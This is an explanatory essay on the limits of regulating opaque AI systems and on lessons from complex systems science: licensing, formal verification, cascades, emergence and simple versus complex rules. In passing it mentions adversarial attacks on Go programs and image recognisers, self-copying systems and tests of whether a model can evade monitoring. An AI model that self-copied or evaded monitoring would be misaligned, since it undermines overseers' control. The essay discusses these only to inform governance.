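# The limits of regulating opaque and complex AI systems, and what complex systems science offers

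## What regulators need from a system, and why trained AI does not supply it

AI regulation is the law and official practice that governments use to try to limit the harm done by artificial intelligence systems. Much of it borrows from product safety law, which usually relies on direct regulation. Under direct regulation, rules state how a maker must build a system or how the system must behave, and officials enforce them by inspecting the system itself. This has worked for lifts, aircraft and reactors, but it fits badly with AI systems that engineers build by training. One problem is opacity, which means that nobody can explain or predict a system's behaviour by examining it, or that outsiders cannot get the access to try. Another is that AI systems act on people and on one another, so some harms do not come from any single product. Scientists who study complex systems, in which many parts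 interact and make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts, have long dealt with similar problems in power grids and financial markets. The legal scholar Noam Kolt and co-authors have drawn principles for AI governance from that research.

### The inspector and the lift brake

A rule for passenger lifts might require the brake to hold a fully loaded car still when the power fails. That is a specification, a statement precise enough for two inspectors to agree on whether a given brake satisfies it. The inspector then needs a way to verify compliance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system complies with a stated requirement, from evaluation, which measures how well the system performs or what effects it has on society. An inspector can verify the brake in an afternoon by loading the car with weights, cutting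 the power and watching whether the car moves. Direct regulation also needs someone who can be held responsible for a failure. If the brake slips a year later, an investigator can take it apart and find out whether the factory fitted a weak spring or the maintenance firm let the lining wear down.

An afternoon is enough to test an elevator's brake only because engineers understand friction. A brake that holds a heavy car will hold a lighter one, on any floor and with anyone inside, so one measurement covers an unlimited number of cases. Regulators seldom state the assumption that a test result extends to untested cases, since mechanical engineering gives them little reason to doubt it.

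In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) said that the rules on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches all require providers to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before they sell it. Such criteria are hard to specify for AI. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that an aircraft should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to, whereas a general AI system has countless uses and so many ways to do harm that no one can list them all. Aircraft are complex too, but *AI, Complexity, and Regulation* (Weissinger, 2021) points out that their regulation benefits from measurable objectives and uniform subsystems. An objective such as fairness, however, changes its meaning from case to case.

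### What training leaves behind

Russell told the senators that for most of its history, AI resembled other branches of engineering. Designers broke a task into components, understood each one mathematically and put them together, and they could usually predict the result. A lending program built this way might contain a line that refuses every applicant below a certain income, and an auditor could find that line and object to it.

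A neural network contains no such line. It is a very large arithmetic formula that turns an input, coded as numbers, into an output, using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out random and the output is noise. The training program then feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

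new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss / ∂weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for each example, and Russell estimated that training takes quintillions of small adjustments or more. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word. The version of ChatGPT he described had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on several hundred billion words.

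Two more rounds of training follow. In fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, the network learns from conversations in which paid people play both the user and the machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people rank possible answers, and the training program turns the rankings into a measure of quality, which it uses to adjust the weights again. Russell credited this last round with reducing racist remarks and help with bioweapons, though it did not eliminate them.

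A trained network's refusal to help with bioweapons comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, rather than from a rule that someone wrote. An inspector can read the training program and the formula that engineers wrote, but the formula may be identical in a model that refuses and a model that complies. Printing out the weights gives the inspector a list of decimals, and a single weight can play a part in answers about poison, cookery and tax. Russell called such networks black boxes even for people who can open them, because what they find inside is largely impossible to understand. When CNN (2023) asked him whether anyone knows how large language models work, he answered that to a first approximation no one does, although he could explain how to make one. Researchers have since learned to link some internal features to recognisable concepts, but they are still far from being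 able to tell what a model will do by inspecting it.

Testing cannot fill the gap for trained AI as it does for the brake. The physics of friction connects the cases a brake tester has tried with those the tester has not, and trained AI has no counterpart to it. Russell's group showed that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by adopting an odd but legal style of play. An attacker can make a standard image recogniser assign a photograph to any category by altering a few pixels in a way the eye cannot see. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the general point that good performance on a finite set of tests cannot guarantee a network's behaviour across the unbounded conditions of real use.

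Tests do support a weaker, statistical claim. Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials, drawn from the same conditions as real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A service that answers a billion requests a day could stay within that bound and still fail nearly a million times daily. The bound also no longer holds once users do things that the sample left out. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes to turn statistics of this general type into a certificate with legal force, using established methods that measure how robust a network is to limited changes in its input. That would suit a camera that classifies road signs better than an open-ended conversation,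 where the next request may not be a small variation on anything in the test.

### Secrecy, missing expertise and unreadable systems

Regulators who complain of opacity may mean quite different obstacles, and an order to disclose removes only one of them.

The simplest obstacle is secrecy, when the company has the information and will not hand it over. Russell blamed the secrecy of social media companies for the lack of large-scale experiments on whether their recommender systems manipulate users, and he asked for a legal right of access for research, which a legislature can grant by statute. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches how far such a right might go in a licensing scheme for the most capable models. The licensing agency would have full access to the trained model, could run its own experiments from a private collection of tests, and could conclude that a model in its current form does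 not meet the requirement.

Sometimes the agency has the files but nobody on its staff can interpret them. It then needs money for salaries and training, or hired auditors, rather than more disclosure. (An audit is a structured check of a system or its maker against stated criteria, by someone other than the team that built it.) In *Rational Opacity*, written for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala asks for technical audits "that regulators are actually equipped to conduct". But training can only pass on what somebody already knows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that existing schemes, such as those for nuclear operators, certify people's understanding of engineered systems whose theory is settled, and that the theory of advanced AI is less developed. It also notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be understandable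 to the people who oversee them, but does not specify how much those people must understand.

Inherent unreadability remains even after the company has opened every file and the agency has hired the best people in the field. Marwala describes consequential decisions that not even the engineers who built the system can fully explain. The American Enterprise Institute essay *Who will monitor the AI monitors and what should they watch* says that even insiders are still learning what their own systems can do. A disclosure order therefore cannot give the regulator an understanding that the developer lacks. It can still be worth having, because an agency that holds the weights can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's summary.

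### Keeping the agency without the inspection

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues that regulators could analyse earlier technologies, write specifications for them and audit them against the rules, but can do none of this directly with deep learning systems, whose behaviour emerges unpredictably from training instead of following from a design. The paper still favours a specialist regulator, because delegating oversight to an expert agency has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, both high-risk sectors. It would change the agency's tasks, so that the agency contains the risks of today's opaque models while governments support research into AI architectures that engineers can prove safe. It proposes consolidating authority, licensing developers, compelling disclosure about training data and modelling, formally verifying how systems behave, and giving the authorities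 the capacity to intervene fast.

In his testimony, Russell described how several of these pieces might work. Government would license providers and register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He thought the burden tolerable, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new restaurants open each year. A system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to be taken off the market immediately, and its provider might be fined. In Handelsblatt he called such prohibitions behavioural red lines, and his examples included posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Nobody can write a specification for "safe", so the red lines instead list a few acts that most people would recognise as unacceptable. Russell acknowledged that complying with such rules is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

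If no one can check a trained network against a specification, however, no current developer can earn a licence that requires such a check. Russell accepts this implication, and told the senators that the provider must show that the system meets the criteria and "if that's not possible, so be it." On that reading, licensing amounts to a ban on the most capable models until the science improves. An agency could instead accept test results and written arguments as sufficient evidence, but the licence would then mean much less than an aircraft's certificate, since no theory like aerodynamics extends the results to untested conditions. The 2025 article's two tracks make most sense as a sequence, with containment now and proof later. In the meantime, how strict to make the licence is a political choice about how much unproven risk to allow.

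There are also practical problems. *Certified Safe* advises applicants to avoid changing a model under review where they can, because further fine-tuning means repeating much of the earlier work, but commercial developers revise their models often. Fast intervention is possible only if somebody can switch the system off. A company can withdraw an online service in minutes, but it cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. Russell warned in 2023 that the spread of openly available models would make enforcement harder.

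*Observe, inspect, modify* (Ferrari, Dijck and Bosch, 2025) objects to the picture of AI as a mysterious force. It argues, based on the oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act, that regulators can observe, inspect and modify generative AI systems. An agency can indeed log a model's outputs, examine the data behind it and order the developer to retrain it, all without reading its weights. Regulators of medical devices already rely on measured results in a similar way. But logs record only what a model has done so far, and retraining changes the weights in ways that no one can check by reading them. The objection strengthens the case for disclosure and licensing, but it does not refute the claim about prediction.

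### How far formal proof reaches

Formal verification is the most scientifically demanding proposal in *When code isn't law*. It means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification for every input the specification covers, with a computer checking each step of the proof. In *Cyber Defence*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz explains that experts can do this by hand, but it takes them years. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make the work far cheaper. He reasoned that a language model can write nonsense along the way without doing harm, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

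This has begun to happen for ordinary software. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem reported results for 123 open-source libraries, which RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* summarises. Anthropic's model Claude converted existing tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in those libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also repaired faults it found and proved the repaired versions. One fault, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it for years. Direct regulation of conventional code could therefore become stricter than it has ever been. However, each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into its proof, and the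 work so far concerns single-threaded programs for one family of processors in a simulated environment.

A large trained network is also software, but the main obstacle to settling its behaviour with the same technique is again the specification. "This program never writes outside its own memory" is a statement about the states of a machine, so a checker can work with it. Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much such a statement helps. Researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs, meaning violations of a rule that the program should obey. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a method based on informal correctness proofs found eight of the bugs when the model had to infer the rule, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. Some newer models could recall many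 of the older bugs without seeing any code, so memory may have raised the scores, but it does not readily explain so wide a gap, because the same model was used in both conditions.

A proof checker can establish that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement is the right one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a widely used proof checker and its library, examined the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and certified both the statement and the proof. In that case, mathematicians had known since 1859 what they wanted to prove. For a language model, the statement would have to be something like "it never gives advice that helps a poisoner", and no one knows how to define that over strings of text, because the same paragraph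 about a lethal dose can help both a poisoner and a nurse.

The structure of a neural network also makes proofs difficult. Programmers write each function in conventional code for a purpose, so a prover can state what each function guarantees and combine the guarantees. Training produces layers of weights without assigning a purpose to any of them. Checking every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of just 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 3,000 words. Engineers can still prove narrow claims, for instance that a slight change in brightness will not alter how a small network labels a particular image. They can also prove things about the conventional software around a model, such as the program that decides which files it may open. Such proofs help with containment, though Metz cautions that verified applications may still behave in ways their designers did not anticipate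 once real people use them.

### When the harm lies between systems

Attribution looks easier to fix. Marwala notes that most jurisdictions have not yet established who is responsible when an autonomous system makes a mistake. One company may train the model, another fine-tune it, a third build it into a product, and a customer type the request. A legislature could still make the provider liable regardless of fault, without needing to understand the model's weights. Responsibility is harder to assign when several systems each work as intended but their interaction causes damage. Complex systems science has a vocabulary for describing such cases.

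Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that no one designed into any single part and no one could see by examining one part. A traffic jam, for example, can form on an unobstructed road although no driver wants one. In a feedback loop, a process's output changes its later input, which amplifies or damps the effect. Russell's example is a recommender system that learns from users' clicks. What it shows users alters their tastes, which changes the later clicks it learns from. He cited theory and simulations suggesting that such systems make people's habits more predictable, and he expected people's views to become more extreme as a result.

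Coupling describes how strongly and how quickly a change in one component affects another. Two trading programs that respond to each other's prices within milliseconds are tightly coupled, unlike two shops that revise their prices once a month. Tight coupling leaves little time to stop a cascade, which is a failure that spreads from one component to others that depend on it. In a power grid, for example, a cascade can start when one line trips and its load shifts to the next line and overheats it.

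Tail risk is the risk of a rare outcome so large that it can dominate total expected harm. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people adds 100 expected deaths a year, twice as many as a fault that kills 50 people every year. An inspector who watched both for a decade would very probably see deaths only from the fault. This calculation also assumes that someone knows the odds. The AEI essay cites the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, and predicts that AI will produce surprises whose odds cannot be measured.

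## The argument from complex systems science

In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue that AI policy should learn from research on complex systems, because AI models, the way companies train them and the settings in which people use them all behave like such systems. They take their definition of a complex system from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote that inferring the properties of the whole from its parts is "not a trivial matter", but did not claim that it was impossible. People who accept his premise have since used it to argue for early precaution, for waiting, and for giving up on state regulation altogether.

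### The five properties

The inputs to AI have grown exponentially. According to Kolt and colleagues, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) rose on average four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, if a legislature needs three years to pass a law, the newest models will use 64 to 125 times as much training compute as those its members first debated. But harm will not necessarily grow at the same rate.

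As training compute increases, a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls along a fairly regular curve called a power law. The formula is loss ≈ a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and researchers fit the constants a and b to data. With b at 0.05, roughly the value in early studies of language models, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Kolt and colleagues contrast this regularity with specific abilities, which are hard to predict and can seem to appear suddenly. GPT-3, released in 2020, resembled its predecessors in structure but could pick up a new task from a few examples. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, while earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected those problems to remain too hard for AI for several years.

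Feedback loops are the third property. An algorithm that estimates house prices can influence what sellers ask, and the resulting sales then enter its later estimates. Text from language models also ends up in the training data of later models, and companies use models to label data and to test other models for safety. The damage depends on how much error each generation of models passes to the next. If each generation adds a new error e and inherits a fraction g of the previous total, the total error settles at e/(1 − g), which is about 1.1e when g is 0.1 and 20e when g is 0.95. Experiments suggest that developers can influence g. Ilia Shumailov and co-authors found in 2024 that models degraded badly when each generation trained mainly on the output of the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors found in the same year that keeping the original human data in the training set prevented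 this collapse.

The remaining two properties are cascades and the rare, very large failures they can produce. The journal article calls these failures catastrophic, while an earlier version, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), calls them tail risks. Many products now run on the same few foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt. Suppose that 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day, and the chance that all of them fail on the same day is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If all 100 inherit the same flaw from one model, they all fail together on an average of one day in a hundred, which is still an average of one failure a day. Testing any single product would show a 1% failure rate in both cases.

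### How failures multiply

The simplest model of a cascade also describes the early spread of a disease. One component fails, and each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1.

An R of 0.5 gives an average of 2 failures per cascade, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. Lowering R from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore cuts the expected number of failures by 90%, although it weakens each component's influence on its neighbours by only 9%. Above R = 1, a cascade that does not die out by chance keeps spreading until few components are left to fail.

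Cascades near the threshold also vary greatly in size. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, about half of all cascades at R = 0.99 end after one or two failures. The average is 100 failures because a few cascades run into the thousands. A set of twenty incident reports may well include none of the large cascades that cause most of the harm.

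In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and co-authors worked out what happens when two networks depend on each other. They had in mind the Italian blackout of 2003, in which failing power stations disabled parts of a communications network, which in turn disabled more power stations. In their model, every node in one network needs a partner in the other, and a node works only while it belongs to the largest connected cluster on its own side. Suppose that the links are random, with k links per node on average, and that an accident leaves only a fraction p of the nodes in the first network. The fraction P that still works at the end satisfies

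P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. It is squared because a node needs such a link in both networks. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

With four links per node, the working cluster in a single network shrinks gradually, reaching zero when the accident has removed 75% of the nodes. The paired networks collapse once 39% have gone. At that point the share of nodes still working drops from about 31% to almost none, so an operator would not see a gradual decline into failure. Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin then showed that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner.

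These results are theorems about idealised networks. In 2017 Mert Korkali and co-authors compared the model with simulations that included the physics of electricity flow and let operators steer the grid through the communications network. In all but the most extreme case, tighter links between power and communications made the system less vulnerable. Connecting two systems can spread failures or help people contain them, depending on what the connection carries. Kolt and colleagues do not estimate R for AI or map which systems depend on which. Their most vivid example, in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres running AI, is hypothetical. The mathematics does show that a regulator should measure how many other systems fail when one does.

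### Boundaries and tight coupling

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature were easier to understand than his definition suggests, because they consist of parts within parts. He explained why they have this structure with two imaginary watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per piece, Tempus finishes a watch about four times in 100,000 attempts, while Hora finishes a unit about nine times in ten. By Simon's calculation, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Evolution should therefore favour systems made of stable parts.

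Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because interactions within a part are strong and fast while those between parts are weak and slow. In a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions within them, the temperature evens out inside each room within minutes but takes hours to even out across the building. An engineer can therefore study one room over a short period without considering the others, and needs only each room's average temperature over a longer period.

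Near-decomposability would help a regulator, since it allows inspection one part at a time. The economist Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, lists non-decomposability among the properties of the AI ecosystem but does not measure it. How decomposable a system is depends partly on its design. A model that drafts letters on an isolated machine is well separated from other systems. A company removes that separation when it gives the same model a payment account and lets it talk to other firms' models, and Kolt and colleagues accordingly treat the degree of interconnection as a central factor in judging risk.

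The sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984) by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. He argued that serious accidents are a normal, if rare, consequence of a design when its parts interact in ways operators do not expect and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling it needed. Perrow added that safety devices can add to the risk, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

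He also saw a dilemma for management, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. An organisation cannot easily have both. AI governance faces the same dilemma, since officials would need discretion to interpret surprising behaviour but might have only minutes to act. Stock exchanges resolve it with automatic trading halts, which fix the response in advance.

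Perrow's theory is limited as a guide to regulation because it has no scale for complexity or coupling that an inspector could apply before an accident. Andrew Hopkins made this objection in 1999 and added that the theory fits only a small class of accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews ran tightly coupled operations for long periods with very few disasters. They attributed this record to constant training and to routinely letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Perrow's theory is best read as a warning about where to look for trouble, and it cannot be used to estimate the odds that an AI system will fail.

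### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The sharpest scientific dispute in this field is over whether new abilities emerge without warning. Jason Wei and co-authors (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps came largely from the scoring. The arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same family of models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which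 gives partial credit.

For example, suppose a model must get ten steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each step.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a correct ten-step answer |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Tracking only finished answers would show a leap from near failure to near mastery, even though accuracy on single steps rose steadily. The leap comes later on longer tasks. A model that is 99% accurate on each step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and it needs 99.9% accuracy per step to reach 90%.

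The reply removes much of the mystery but doesn't solve the regulator's problem. An attacker gains little from software that gets 80% of the way into a bank's network, so for many dangers the relevant score is one that gives no partial credit. Smooth progress on single steps would give useful warning, but only to an evaluator who had already thought of the task, knew its steps and could measure them. In 2024 Schaeffer and a larger group explained why ordinary multiple-choice scores remained difficult to forecast. These scores depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, as well as to the right one, and that is hard to predict from the model's overall loss.

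Experience with newer models supports both sides. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss fell by small amounts, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know which ones.

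Even the loss has since departed from its earlier trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster extending the earlier line would have expected a fall of 0.156 to take about seven years.

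It is less clear what caused the break. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent AI that automates research. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly suggests that two years of ordinary research produced results all at once, just as the company began to use computing capacity it had not yet exploited. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. If either of the first two explanations is right, the power law may still hold, because that law relates loss to compute, while the METR lines relate it to calendar time. But regulators have to plan by the calendar, and a trend that had been steady for more than three years was a poor guide to the fourth year.

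### Three principles and the cost of waiting

Kolt and colleagues draw three principles from complex systems science. One is early and scalable intervention, which means that authorities should be able to act before harm has fully appeared, and everywhere a system runs. If a flaw turns up in a widely used automated trading tool, officials who review its users one by one will be too slow, so some oversight may have to be automated. Another is adaptive governance, in which institutions keep gathering information and revising their rules in response, as managers of fisheries and forests do. They examine four frameworks, from the United States, China and the European Union, and find that none states what information would lead to a change. They consider this partly an advantage, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency.

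The third principle concerns how much evidence an authority needs before it acts. Regulators often wait for proof, but in a complex system it may arrive only when action has become costly or useless. Kolt and colleagues borrow another of Simon's ideas, satisficing, which means making a decision that is good enough given the available information. An agency might tighten a safety standard as soon as interim test results show a dangerous ability. The legal form of this idea is the precautionary principle, which often requires the maker of a risky product to show that it is safe. Critics object that precaution fails a cost-benefit test because it sacrifices the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues answer that where harm spreads exponentially, the costs of delay multiply, while the costs of early action usually just add up.

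A numerical example shows when that answer applies. Suppose a fault has done €1 million of harm and the harm doubles every five days. After thirty days it reaches €64 million, an increase of €63 million. A restriction that costs €100,000 a day costs €3 million over the same period, whether or not the danger is real. Even if officials see only a 10% chance that the harm will spread this way, the expected cost of thirty days' inaction is €6.3 million, so the restriction is cheaper. If the harm would instead grow by a fixed €1 million every five days, the expected cost of inaction falls to €600,000, and the restriction costs more than it is expected to save.

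Exponential growth alone does not require action on the first day, either. In the doubling case, waiting five days adds €1 million of harm, or €100,000 after allowing for the 10% chance, and saves €500,000 in restrictions. If a test could settle the question within those five days, the officials should wait for it. This assumes that a restriction works as well on day six as on day one, which is false if the problem can no longer be contained by then, for example because a disease has crossed a border or thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. Kolt and colleagues make this point about pandemic lockdowns, which may become harder to justify with time because late ones no longer contain anything. The strongest reason to act very early is therefore that the harm will soon be irreversible.

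The restriction also has to slow the harm substantially. If it only lengthens the doubling time from five days to six, the harm still grows 32-fold in a month. The restriction may also cause harms that multiply, if it holds back a technology on which others would have built. Anyone applying this argument to AI would have to show case by case that a harm spreads like an infection. The harm from a self-copying program plausibly does, but the harm from a biased hiring tool grows in proportion to the number of applicants it screens.

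### Many responses or one simple rule

Complexity research offers conflicting arguments about how elaborate the rules should be. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces D different disturbances, a controller has R different responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain possible. To hold the system to a single outcome, the controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. On this view, an agency that can only fine a company or ban its product would have far too few responses for the range of things a general-purpose model can do.

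Andrew Haldane, then an executive director of the Bank of England, argued the reverse in "The dog and the frisbee", a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A frisbee's flight depends on wind and spin and is hard to calculate, but a dog can catch one by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Bank regulators, by contrast, had made their rules more complex. The international Basel rules on bank capital grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in their third version, and they let banks weight each asset by its estimated risk. Using data on about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, Haldane and Madouros found that a simple leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, was better than the risk-weighted measure at distinguishing the banks that later failed. They argued that when data on rare events are limited, a complicated rule overfits past data and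 fails to predict the next crisis.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ashby's law has a condition. It assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes unless the controller responds differently to each. That isn't true of a bank with enough capital, which can absorb losses from property loans or currency trading without anyone having to tell them apart. Ashby gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which blocks blows and bites alike. Limits on the files an AI agent can open, or on the money it can spend in an hour, work the same way. They protect against mistakes that no one has listed, as long as those mistakes can't cause harm without exceeding the limits.

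A simple rule fails when the number it limits does not track the danger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, which they will not cross until they can monitor models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the exchange of data but objected that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137 on an index of general capability, while OpenAI's o3 has a higher loss, 0.902, but scores 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

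Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to manipulate the measure once it became a limit, and that a cap on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning. He would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Combining checks is closer to Ashby's position than relying on a single limit. Haldane could defend his simple ratio because he could test it on a sample of banks that had failed in a financial crisis. AI regulators have no comparable set of disasters to test a simple measure on, so they cannot yet know which one to trust.

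### From the science to institutions

In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues ask how far complex systems science can guide international policy. They call complexity a "useful heuristic" but concede that whether it leads to specific tools is still an open question. The 18 authors include the political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation, and the ecologist Simon Levin.

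Some of their proposals draw on complex systems science more than others. They advise policymakers to look for negative feedback loops, which dampen a change, and cite product liability as one, because a company that must pay when its product injures people has a reason to fix it. They therefore oppose any blanket exemption of AI companies from liability, and would combine liability law with disclosure duties and voluntary standards. They also favour a global observatory to track incidents, assess risks and identify thresholds at which the situation becomes unacceptable, and hotlines between rival governments to carry warnings in a crisis. Finally, they propose publicly funded computing centres and research hubs to reduce dependence on a few firms. They link this to complexity by arguing that concentration stops corrective feedback from forming, though ordinary competition policy could lead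 to the same recommendation.

LaForge and colleagues hope that well-chosen interventions could move AI from a harmful attractor to a better one. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. In a lake, for example, ecologists can measure the phosphorus level at which clear water turns murky and the lower level at which it clears again. Nobody has identified the corresponding variables for the world's use of AI, so "attractor" is a metaphor there and means little more than a situation that tends to persist.

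Phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, raise a similar problem. In *Complex systems science in the AI era*, a researcher describes the reasoning abilities of large models as a typical phase transition that occurs once the number of parameters passes a threshold. Physicists can say at what temperature water freezes and how that changes with pressure. In 2024, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and co-authors came close to doing the same for small models trained on an artificial language. They used a theory of how clusters form in networks to predict how the point of sudden improvement would move. No one has an equivalent theory for the abilities of a commercial language model.

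Complex systems science does not settle how institutions should be structured either. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* favours polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities share decisions, because it adapts better and survives the failure of any one authority. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell instead wanted to consolidate authority in a specialist agency. Perrow's dilemma suggests that both approaches have an advantage, because local bodies notice more and a central body can act quickly.

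### Restraint, or no regulation at all

Several writers accept that AI is complex and conclude that governments should do less. Dean Ball, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes neural networks as emergent orders, a term he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek for systems that arise from human action but without human design. Training finds whatever works, and the result need not make sense to people. Ball also draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to carry out all the steps. He predicts that rules demanding perfect explainability will age badly.

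Ball's conclusion about explainability is sound, but it does not rule out most regulation. Nobody has proved that large neural networks as a class are irreducible in Wolfram's sense, and even if they are, an evaluator can still test a model by running it and observing what it does. Rough prediction can be possible even when exact prediction is not, as with traffic. Ball expects engineers to make these systems fairly and perhaps very predictable. A law could then set a tolerable failure rate and leave it to researchers to explain how the systems work.

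Howell is similarly sceptical of the rules themselves. She wrote in 2024 that European law and the American government's rules for its own agencies manage risks that officials have already identified in particular products and uses. Both also depend on finding a single accountable person, although the harm may come from many systems interacting. She asks for "regulatory humility", by which she means admitting that such rules do not guarantee safety and that surprises will come. Kolt and colleagues also object that the EU's definition of systemic risk covers only actual or reasonably foreseeable effects. They want institutions that can deal with the unforeseen, while Howell calls for a wider discussion of how society should cope with uncertainty and does not propose a mechanism.

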